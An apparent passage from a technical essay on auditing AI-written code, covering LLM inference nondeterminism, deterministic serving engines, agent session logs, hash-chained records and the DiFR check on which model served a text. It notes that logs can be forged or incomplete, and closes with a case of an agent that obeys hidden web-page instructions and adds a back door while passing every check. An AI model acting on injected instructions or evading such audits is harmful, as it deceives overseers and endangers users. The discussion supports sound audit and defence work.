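| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialized variants, and possibly only two weeks for previews. The three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 seems to fall short of the six-month minimum. Some customers may be able to keep access after a shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity, but an auditor cannot count on this.

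A payment service can easily stay in use for five years, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 will each have lasted about 16 months. Debian's rebuilders can fetch an old compiler from an archive, but OpenAI's customers never had a copy of GPT-5 to archive. Models with published weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

Even while a model is in service, an outside auditor may be unable to send it the original input. In a long session, an agent sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 can use this reasoning only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If an auditor replays the session from an unlinked account, Anthropic's servers drop the reasoning, but the request still succeeds. The model then has less information than it did originally, and the auditor may not notice unless they turn on an optional report of what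 was dropped. An independent rerun would therefore need the producer's cooperation.

### How much generated code varies

Early measurements showed large differences in the programs' behavior as well as their text. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang et al.) tested ChatGPT on 829 programming tasks from three collections, repeating each request. For 75.8% of tasks in CodeContests, the hardest collection, the programs generated for the same task had no test output in common. The figures were 51.0% for APPS and 47.6% for HumanEval. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since current models solve far more such tasks, and correct programs must produce the same test outputs.

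*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, July 2026) examined security flaws in C++ programs that three open-weight models wrote for 851 competition tasks. Each model attempted every task three times at temperature 1. The researchers then used sanitizers to check the programs that compiled and had public tests. Sanitizers are checks the compiler adds to a program that report memory errors and undefined operations as it runs.

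The share of compiled programs with such an error barely changed from one round to the next:

| Model | Lowest of three rounds | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 9.5% | 10.0% |

Each round contained roughly 700 compiled programs per model, and chance alone would produce differences of about this size. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the error rate is a property of the models rather than the result of one unlucky sample. Their claim covers only short competition programs written by these three models, which are much weaker than the best current ones.

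The study reports only overall rates, which don't show whether the same flaw returns whenever a model repeats a task. Suppose that in each round, 9 of 100 tasks produce a flawed program. If they are the same nine tasks every time, the model has a consistent weakness and asking again will not help. If they are a different nine each time, a second attempt would usually be clean. The overall rate is 9% in both cases. The study's released data include the result for every program, so someone could work out which case is closer to the truth.

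The study's model checker, a tool that analyzes a program without running it to find inputs that would cause an error, also gave inconsistent results. It had a limit of 60 seconds per file, and two runs with the same configuration disagreed on 537 of the 8,918 programs because a busier machine completes less of the analysis in that time. (The paper also gives 537 as the number of programs that the sanitizers flagged and the model checker did not, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.) An auditor who wants repeatable results from such a tool should limit its steps instead of its time.

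### What a working seed would give an auditor

If a provider kept every model available and guaranteed that a fixed seed would repeat its output exactly, an auditor could rerun the recorded request and compare the files. This would answer the second of the four questions, whether the named model and prompt produced this source. With today's best-effort seeds, a match is still good evidence, because a long program is very unlikely to come out identical by chance. A mismatch proves little, because rerunning an accurate record can also produce different output, so the check cannot reliably expose a false record.

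Even a guarantee that the same seed always produces the same output would not show whether the program is correct. If seed 12345 produces a payment service that rejects lowercase IBANs, every rerun under that guarantee will produce the same defect.

Even a seed that reproduced its output perfectly would not show what other seeds produce. Suppose a model writes a flawed version of the service in 9% of runs. An auditor who tries 32 different seeds has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed version, but rerunning a single seed would only produce the same program each time. The producer also chooses which seed to record, so they could try fifty, keep the result they like best and give the auditor a request that reproduces it perfectly.

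Using one seed to compare different prompts, as OpenAI suggested, does little to test them under the same conditions. Even a small change to the prompt changes the probabilities, and once the two outputs differ by a token, the shared random numbers no longer correspond to the same choices. The comparison is then little better than one ordinary run of each prompt. A team that wants to know whether adding a sentence to its specification has made the code safer should run both versions many times with different seeds and compare the error rates.

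## Making model servers give the same output every time

OpenAI's demonstration in the previous section produced four different texts from five identical requests, even though the temperature was zero. The model's probabilities change slightly between runs because computers round the result of every addition, and a server adds the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing.

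The standard fix comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The fix slows the server, and engineers have since worked mainly on reducing the slowdown.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractions in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of leading digits and round off the rest. Language models commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three decimal digits of precision. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, so any result between the two must round to one of them.

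Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \;\to\; 0.0043 + 1 \;\to\; 1.0078125$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1 + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1$$

In the first line, the small numbers together are large enough to push the total up to the next step, while in the second each one is rounded away. A 32-bit format gives the same answer for both orders here, but with other numbers the order can still change the total, even in 64-bit arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

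### How a server's load changes the order

Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work at the same time (114 in one version of Nvidia's H100). To use the cores efficiently, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size changes constantly as requests arrive and finish. Each operation on the GPU is carried out by a small program called a kernel, which divides the work differently for different batch sizes.

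Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a kernel that adds up four numbers for each request on a chip with two cores. If there are four requests, each core takes two of them and adds each request's numbers from left to right. If there is only one request, the second core would have nothing to do, so the kernel gives each core half of the numbers and then adds the two halves:

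$$\text{four requests: } ((a+b)+c)+d \qquad\qquad \text{one request: } (a+b)+(c+d)$$

Suppose $a$ is 1 and the other three are 0.003. In BF16 the first order gives 1 and the second gives 1.0078125. Real kernels usually keep the running total in a more precise format, which reduces these differences but does not remove them.

Three operations in a language model add up long rows of numbers in this way. One of them, normalization, sums the squares of the list of numbers that represents each token, then uses the result to rescale the list. Each core handles whole lists when the batch contains many tokens, but the kernel may split a list between cores when there are few.

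Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time, and each number it produces is a sum of many products. The kernel cuts the result into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A result with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns makes only 64 tiles of the usual size, which would leave 50 of the H100's 114 cores idle. To use the idle cores, the kernel may split each sum among several cores. For very small batches, it may also use a different hardware instruction, which adds the numbers in a different order.

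Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the kernel may give each core 250 tokens if four cores are free, or 500 if only two are. The server also cuts long prompts into chunks, and where it cuts can depend on the other prompts in the queue.

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, so the batch size doesn't change the result. For attention, Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Keeping the same order can make the kernel slower, because some cores stay idle when the batch is small and the kernel can't use the fastest method for each batch size.

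### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a model with published weights, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". More differences appeared later in the answers. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

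The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which wrote 1,000 short texts on one GPU. This took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal. The lab had not yet seriously tried to optimize the kernels.

Queens is part of New York City, so the first split did no harm. A similar split between `trim` and `to_uppercase` would change which IBANs the payment service accepts. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such differences affect an answer, using 1,319 school mathematics problems run through Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature zero and three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, mostly just in how the model reached its answer, and the final answer changed on 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, but the 33 changed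 answers would still matter to an auditor who had to explain one of them.

### Thread timing and numerical precision

Before September 2025, people usually blamed varying outputs on the timing of parallel threads. They believed that thousands of threads added their results to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Yuan and colleagues describe the order of addition as "determined by thread scheduling", in a passage that Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes.

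As its main evidence, the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit. Adding to a shared total in arbitrary order requires an operation called an atomic add, which text generation normally does not use. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return the same results. But each user controls only their own request, and the rest of the load is random to them.

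If this is right, a request that runs alone should always give the same output. But *BLOCKLOCK* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports that on an H100 with Nvidia's standard attention kernel, one prompt produced several different texts at temperature zero although nothing else was in the batch. In one case a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step that BF16 allows at that size, and this reversed the order of the top two tokens. The variation stopped when the researchers switched that kernel off, but they did not establish its cause. Server load may still be the main cause of varying output, as the lab argues, but anyone who needs repeatable output should also test each kernel alone.

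Yuan and colleagues were mainly interested in precision. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 setups for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Number format | Accuracy, AIME 2024 mathematics | Answer length, same test | Accuracy, easy coding tasks | Answer length, same tasks |
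|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit) | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 1.67 points | 5,508 tokens |
| FP16 (16-bit, more digits) | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 1.28 points | 4,283 tokens |
| FP32 (32-bit) | 0 | 0 | 0.37 points | 263 tokens |

The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so nine points is about three problems. The model is small and old, but like current models it writes long chains of reasoning, and each extra token is another chance for its outputs to diverge.

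The shifts can also be much larger than the one millionth in the previous section's IBAN example. In one case from the study, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In a different setup, given the same text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

32-bit arithmetic makes the shifts so small that they rarely change a token, even between different types of GPU, but it doesn't guarantee identical output, as the coding results show. Batch-invariant kernels do guarantee identical output under any load, but only if the hardware stays the same.

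### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Many organizations that run their own models use vLLM or SGLang, which are open-source inference engines. Both now have a mode based on batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two further changes that SGLang needed.

Deterministic mode changes how the server splits long prompts. If two 6,000-token prompts arrive and the server can process 8,192 tokens at once, it normally takes the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of the first determines where the second is split. In deterministic mode, the server splits prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

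The other change makes seeds work at temperatures above zero. SGLang uses each request's own seed to generate a random number for every possible token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the right distribution, this method is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities, and it doesn't depend on the other requests. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs in this mode still changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used temperature zero or `top_p`. The outputs stayed the same when every request sampled with only a temperature.

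In LMSYS's own tests, 50 runs produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode but only one in deterministic mode. The two faster attention kernels took 34% longer on average in deterministic mode than in normal mode. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

An earlier version of vLLM's *batch invariance* required Nvidia's H- or B-series chips, but the current vLLM page also lists support for older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel.

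With both engines, every request in a batch has to use the slower kernels even if only one user needs repeatable output. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown on SGLang in *LLM-42*. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second, but the total fell to 415 when one of the eleven needed deterministic output.

### Four ways to reduce the cost

LLM-42, developed at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, uses the fast kernels first and checks the result afterwards:

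1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the normal way.
2. It runs the model again over these tokens in a group of fixed size, so the kernels always add in the same order. This is much faster than generating them, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the next one with the token from the check and discards the rest. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check.
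4. It continues generating from there.

Users receive only checked tokens, so the final text does not depend on what happened in the fast step. With one deterministic request among eleven, Gond and colleagues measured 911 tokens per second, close to the normal 931. Their server had to generate 7% more tokens with groups of 32 and 46% more with groups of 256.

Zhao and colleagues got less favorable results for LLM-42. With groups of 64, it discarded 18% of the tokens from Qwen3-8B and 45% of those from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models send each token through only some parts of the network, and a tiny difference may change which parts. When every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels, although Gond and colleagues found it faster in all but one of their tests. Newer engines may explain some of this difference. Xin and colleagues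 found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in a newer version as in the one LLM-42 was built on.

CoRun, from Nanjing University and Tencent, keeps the batch size constant instead. Most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size does not change. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. For 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits large jobs that keep the batch full. With a single active request, it became slower than batch-invariant kernels once the padding exceeded 64 places.

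BlockLock processes prompts together but gives each one a row of standard width, so a prompt of 180 tokens, for example, goes into a row of 192. Ordinary padding makes every row as long as the longest prompt in the batch, so a request's row changes with its neighbors. When Qi and colleagues changed only the neighbors, 53% of pairs of runs gave identical text with ordinary padding, compared with 100% with BlockLock. In batches of four on vLLM, BlockLock took 5.4% to 6.9% longer than normal serving. The slowdown grows when prompts differ a lot in length, and it was 43.5% in a separate test on a group of code-editing requests. A rerun must also use the same batch size as the original run.

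Many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, but output can vary because the engine chooses the kernel and its settings based on the batch. Detent analyzes the rules for these choices, finds the smallest set of values that need fixing, and replaces them with constants tuned for the traffic the operator expects. For the attention kernel on Llama-3.1-70B, it had to fix only three values. With Detent, Xin and colleagues measured 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per output token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. The highest of those figures come from overloaded servers. Constants tuned for the wrong kind of traffic can be slow, in one case taking more than four times as long as the right ones.

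| System | What stays the same | Measured cost compared with normal serving |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Order of addition in every kernel | 34% more time on average |
| LLM-42 | Size of the group it checks | 2% less output with one deterministic request in eleven |
| CoRun | Size of the batch | 68% more time per generation step with 32 requests |
| BlockLock | Size of the batch and width of its rows | 5% to 7% more time in batches of four |
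| Detent | Choice of kernels and settings | 4% to 17% more time per output token |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the systems, because each comes from the developers' own tests on different models and loads. In a test by Detent's developers that ran both systems on the same model and hardware, LLM-42 was at least 15% slower than Detent on live chat requests, even when only 2% of requests had to be deterministic. LLM-42 was slightly faster at processing long documents in bulk, as long as no more than 20% of requests had to be deterministic.

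### A formal definition, and two modes that fall short of it

These projects do not all promise the same thing. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore propose a definition for the whole server. Fix a configuration, meaning the model weights, number format, hardware and software. For a run $T$ of the server and a request $r$ in it, let $\mathrm{view}_r(T)$ be the sequence of outputs for that request, each consisting of the scores for all possible tokens and the token selected. The server is deterministic if, for any two runs $T_1$ and $T_2$ and any requests $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random generator,

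$$\mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1).$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that one sequence is the beginning of the other, which allows for a run that stopped early. The definition requires the scores to agree in every bit, which is stricter than requiring the same text. It also covers anything a server might do differently, such as changing the batch or reusing stored results from an earlier request.

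Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition, each with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and Triton. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. SGLang with the Triton kernel did not. On Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every test:

| Mode and attention kernel | Different batches | Prompt cut into different chunks | Text generated or read back | Stored results reused |
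|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The numbers show how many comparisons matched. The third test compared the model's scores while generating a text with its scores when reading the same text back as part of a prompt. Reading back is the quick way for an auditor to check a recorded output, so the low numbers matter.

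Part of the cause is that some of Gemma's layers attend only to recent tokens. The FA3 kernel applies that limit only if the longest text in the batch requires it, and applying it changes how the kernel divides the work. SGLang's Triton kernels also use different methods for processing input and generating output.

Score mismatches often leave the selected token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues say these mismatches aren't necessarily bugs. But a mode that vLLM calls batch-invariant failed the batch test on a widely used model, so an auditor needs more evidence than a setting's name.

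Their own engine, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition, assuming the GPU, the compiler and a few other components work correctly. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, more than four times as long as the engine's code.

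As Vosti's makers point out, a server that always returned zero for every score would also satisfy the definition.

### Where the guarantees stop

These guarantees all hold only while the model, GPU type, number format and software version stay the same. Most also require the same number of GPUs, although Xin and colleagues cite kernels that remove that condition. Detent also requires the same constants, because its output could change when the researchers switched to constants tuned for a different load.

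Debian's rebuilders can run an archived compiler on any suitable computer, but an auditor who wants to repeat a model's output in five years also needs a working GPU of the original type.

Little is public about how commercial providers use these methods. According to Gond and colleagues, deterministic inference is "largely confined to debugging and verification", perhaps because fast batch-invariant kernels are hard to develop and maintain. DeepSeek is a partial exception. Qin and colleagues report that it built batch-invariant kernels into the system for training DeepSeek-V4, and Zhao and colleagues report that it uses deterministic execution for debugging and reproducible training. Customers of its hosted service may still not get repeatable output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not promise it either, as the previous section showed.

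AI companies have their own reason to want determinism, because it can improve training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers on one system, and a second system recalculates the probabilities of the same tokens to adjust the model. If the two systems round differently, the model learns from slightly wrong probabilities. In one test by Xin and colleagues, the average reward in ordinary training fell from 0.73 to 0.44 between steps 299 and 500, while the run with Detent reached 0.84 by step 600. AI companies may therefore adopt deterministic kernels more to improve training than because auditors ask for them.

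For now, the team with the payment service could get repeatable output by running a model with published weights on its own server. It would have to keep the weights, the engine version, every setting and access to the same type of GPU. It would also have to test its model, since an engine's deterministic mode can work on Llama and fail on Gemma.

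## Checking a past run: recorded agent sessions and recomputed tokens

A deterministic server always gives the same answer to the same request. But a coding agent's requests also contain the output of the commands it has run, and that output can change even when the model does not. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat a session as one long text. It starts with the opening prompt, after which the model's output $G$ alternates with the results $R$ that the agent's tools return:

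$$\text{prompt},\; G_1,\; R_1,\; G_2,\; R_2,\; \ldots$$

A deterministic model fixes each $G$ only if everything before it is the same. When the agent tests the payment service, Rust's test command prints how long the tests took, perhaps 0.02 seconds in one session and 0.03 in the next. The model then receives different input, and one different digit can change a close choice between `trim` and `to_uppercase`. Larger changes come from a package registry that offers a newer library, an edited web page, the clock, or another agent working on the same files.

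Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on 500 bug-fixing tasks, for a total of 60,000 sessions. Within a combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and a temperature of zero did not reduce the spread. Sessions often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. They did not separate the effects of rounding on the server from those of changes in the agent's surroundings, so it is unclear how much a deterministic server would have helped.

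Stronger models can have steadier averages. In *EvoWeb* (2026), Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Opus 4.8. But results on individual tasks can change between runs even when the average is steady. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero.

### Reading, replaying and running again

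An auditor who has the log of a session can use it in three ways:

| | Calls the model? | Runs commands and tools? | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | No | No | What the agent did, if the log is accurate |
| Replay the session | No, the answers come from the log | Some or all of them | Whether the recorded answers lead to the recorded result |
| Run the task again | Yes | Yes | What the agent does this time |

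Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, calls running the task again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". A different program from the new run is not evidence against the log. New runs help answer the fourth audit question, how the producer would behave if asked again, but the auditor needs many of them. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that it takes about 9 runs to detect a two-point improvement on their benchmark and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

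Replay avoids the model's randomness by reusing its recorded answers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to record every input that could vary and rerun only the surrounding deterministic code. The method fails when that code makes a call that has no match in the log. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore recommends deciding in advance how to handle such calls.

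### A byte-for-byte test for agent sessions

Martin Monperrus, a co-author of the 60,000-session study, has proposed a test that applies the idea of reproducible builds to an agent's log. The log lists every file the agent read, every edit it made and every shell command it ran, in order and with the outputs. The test does not call the model. A session is "execution-reproducible" if it meets two criteria:

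1. **Edits.** The auditor takes the version of the repository from just before the session and applies the logged edits in order. The resulting files must be exactly the ones that the team committed.
2. **Commands.** The auditor runs every logged shell command again, word for word, in the same directory. The output, including error messages, must match the log in every byte.

Monperrus's tool for this is about 120 lines of Python and allows no approximate matches. Some commands from the payment service session would have trouble with that:

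| Command | Result when the auditor runs it again |
|---|---|
| `cat src/iban.rs` (prints a file) | Matches if the file is in the same state as it was then |
| `cargo test` (runs the tests) | Usually differs, because the output includes the time taken |
| `cargo add` (adds a library) | Differs if a newer version has come out |
| `curl` (fetches a web page) | Differs if the page has changed |

The `cargo test` line alone would make most Rust sessions fail, even if nothing had gone wrong. A mismatch shows that the session depended on something outside the log, but the auditor still has to find out whether it mattered. Ignoring differences such as elapsed times would help, but the auditor would then have to trust the rules for what to ignore, as with the looser comparison of Python packages.

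The auditor should work in an isolated copy, because a command that deletes files or uploads code will do so again. They should also read both results, because in the tool's published example it reported the session as reproducible even though it could not check any edits without a repository.

When a session passes the edit criterion, the logged edits are enough to explain the committed code. Monperrus argues that the criterion lets an outsider verify that the agent, not a person, made the changes, but someone could write the code by hand and then invent a log whose edits produce the same files. A failure is often more informative, because it means something else changed the files, such as a person or a code formatter that the agent ran from the shell.

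### What a tamper-evident record has to hold

Recording systems make alterations visible by linking the entries of a log. In the scheme described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), each entry gets a hash computed from the previous entry's hash, its own number and its contents:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, i,\, c_i)$$

If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of later entries. But whoever controls the log can recompute every hash from entry 40 onward and produce a valid chain. Detecting this requires a copy of the latest hash, stored where the log's owner cannot change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it.

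NovaFabric, an open-source recorder, saves each session as a folder containing the model's requests and responses, the tool calls, a description of the software environment and a hash of every evidence file. The team can then seal the folder with a digital signature, a timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. Each of these is limited as evidence. The signature shows that the signer had a particular key, but not who the signer was. Anyone can set up a timestamp service and sign any date, so NovaFabric marks a timestamp as "unanchored" unless it traces back to an authority the auditor has chosen.

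NovaFabric can also replay a session by running the original command again and supplying the recorded answers from the model and supported tools. By default, the replay stops with an error if the program makes a call with no recorded answer or leaves a recorded answer unused at the end. Some sessions cannot be replayed because the recorder started inside a running program and has no command to execute. Others keep only hashes of their tool results, and the results cannot be recovered from the hashes.

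Pollard (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) gives each step in a session an identifier computed from its input and the step before it, so that a replay cannot use a stored answer at the wrong point. In the paper's tests, strict replay made no outside calls in 155 observations, and the integrity check caught all 1,470 deliberate alterations with no false alarms on 120 unaltered records. Pollard covers only the operations the programmer has connected to it. It also cannot show whether a model's answer was true or restore the outside world as it was. If the agent consulted a web page about IBAN formats, the replay returns the recorded text, but the auditor cannot find out what else the site contained that day.

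The hardest problem is a missing entry. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a signed log that passes every check but lists three emails when the company's mail gateway shows four. Two different histories can leave the same log, so checking the log alone cannot tell them apart. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its design goals. It protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives them all. For the payment service, the outside record could come from a network proxy or the company that hosts the repository.

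*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, to check the first section's rule that the agent must not add an unapproved library, the auditor needs the name and version of each library and the list of approved libraries that applied on the day of the run.

Recording adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before it happens. Privacy is a bigger concern. NovaFabric stores full prompts and responses by default, and its scanner for secrets detects only known patterns, so passwords and personal data can end up in the evidence.

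### How DiFR checks which model produced the text

A customer's own log records what the provider sent back, but not which model produced it. A provider might advertise one model and serve a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This saves memory and money but can lower quality. Quality can also drop by accident. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had sometimes kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug caused obvious syntax errors in code and went undetected for weeks.

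Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check for such cases. The name stands for "divergence from reference". Its main version, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the model weights, number format, sampling settings and seed.
2. The provider generates the text. The auditor receives the prompt and the output tokens.
3. The auditor feeds the whole text into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position in one pass. This is several times faster than generating the text.
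4. At each position, the auditor adds the seeded random numbers to the scores, as SGLang does when sampling. The token with the highest total is the one the provider should have chosen.
5. The auditor compares that token's total with the total of the token in the log. The difference is the divergence for that position.
6. The auditor averages the divergence over many tokens and compares the result with the values from honest runs.

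In symbols, let $\ell_i$ be the score of token $i$, $T$ the temperature and $g_i$ the random number from the seed. If $\hat t$ is the auditor's token and $t^*$ the token in the log, the divergence is

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

Large values are cut off at a fixed maximum, so that a few extreme tokens do not dominate the average. Here is the calculation for the IBAN check at temperature 1, with made-up random numbers:

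| | `trim` | `to_uppercase` | `replace` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random number from the seed | 0.31 | 1.30 | −0.40 |
| Total | 2.31 | 2.30 | −0.40 |
| Divergence if the log contains this token | 0 | 0.01 | 2.71 |

The auditor's copy picks `trim`. If the log contains `to_uppercase`, the divergence is only 0.01, and a rounding difference between two servers could explain it. Rounding is very unlikely to explain a log that contains `replace`.

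An ordinary rerun would be useless after one such difference, but DiFR can continue because the auditor's copy of the model reads the tokens in the log, even those it would not have generated. This lets DiFR tolerate the small differences between generating a text and reading it back, and between one type of GPU and another. If the auditor had the same hardware and a deterministic server, comparing the tokens directly would be enough.

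### What DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with published weights, the largest being Qwen3-30B-A3B. On that model, the auditor's token matched the provider's nearly 100% of the time with identical hardware and software, and 97% of the time when the provider used an older type of GPU. With 4-bit weights, 93% of tokens matched. Even with the wrong seed, 85% matched, presumably because one token is far more likely than the others at most positions. A single token is therefore very weak evidence, and the method depends on combining the evidence from many.

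The next table shows how well the average divergence separated faulty setups from honest ones on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch has a higher divergence than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit storage of intermediate results | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
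|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.695 | 0.983 | 0.515 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

DiFR can detect 4-bit quantization from 300 tokens, or a few dozen lines of code. An auditor who needs false alarms in fewer than 1% of honest batches should check more tokens, because under that limit a rescaled version of the measure rises from 0.977 at 300 tokens to 1.000 at 1,000. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from different GPUs, and the differences between those runs were about as large as the effect of the change. When both sides used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

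The auditor has to decide which differences to accept as legitimate. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision in another software library produced differences at least as large as those from 8-bit storage. The researchers left that library out of their main baseline.

They also audited five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, though Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their divergence. High divergence shows that a provider's setup differs from the reference, but the difference may be harmless.

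### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares the numbers inside the model instead of the tokens. While generating, the provider takes the model's internal state $a$ for a token, a list of thousands of numbers, and multiplies it by a random matrix $P$ to get a much shorter list. The auditor does the same with the state $\hat a$ from the trusted copy and measures the distance between the two:

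$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert_2$$

Both sides generate the same matrix from a shared seed, but they do not need to share the sampling seed. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a short list is enough to reveal a difference. The comparison is informative even when both sides would choose the same token, and it detected 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens.

The fingerprints cover only the model's calculation, not the choice of tokens, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and submit perfect fingerprints. They still remove the main financial reason to cheat, since a provider has to run the full model to produce them. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions where the stakes are high.

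### A faithful record of a bad decision

If the payment agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and adds a back door to the service, the session still passes every check in this section. The logged edits reproduce the committed files, the hash chain is intact, and DiFR finds almost no divergence, because the advertised model did produce those tokens from that input.

These checks can help explain a bad decision, though they cannot replace a review of the code. For example, if an agent added a back door after reading a web page, a complete log contains the text of that page just before that change.

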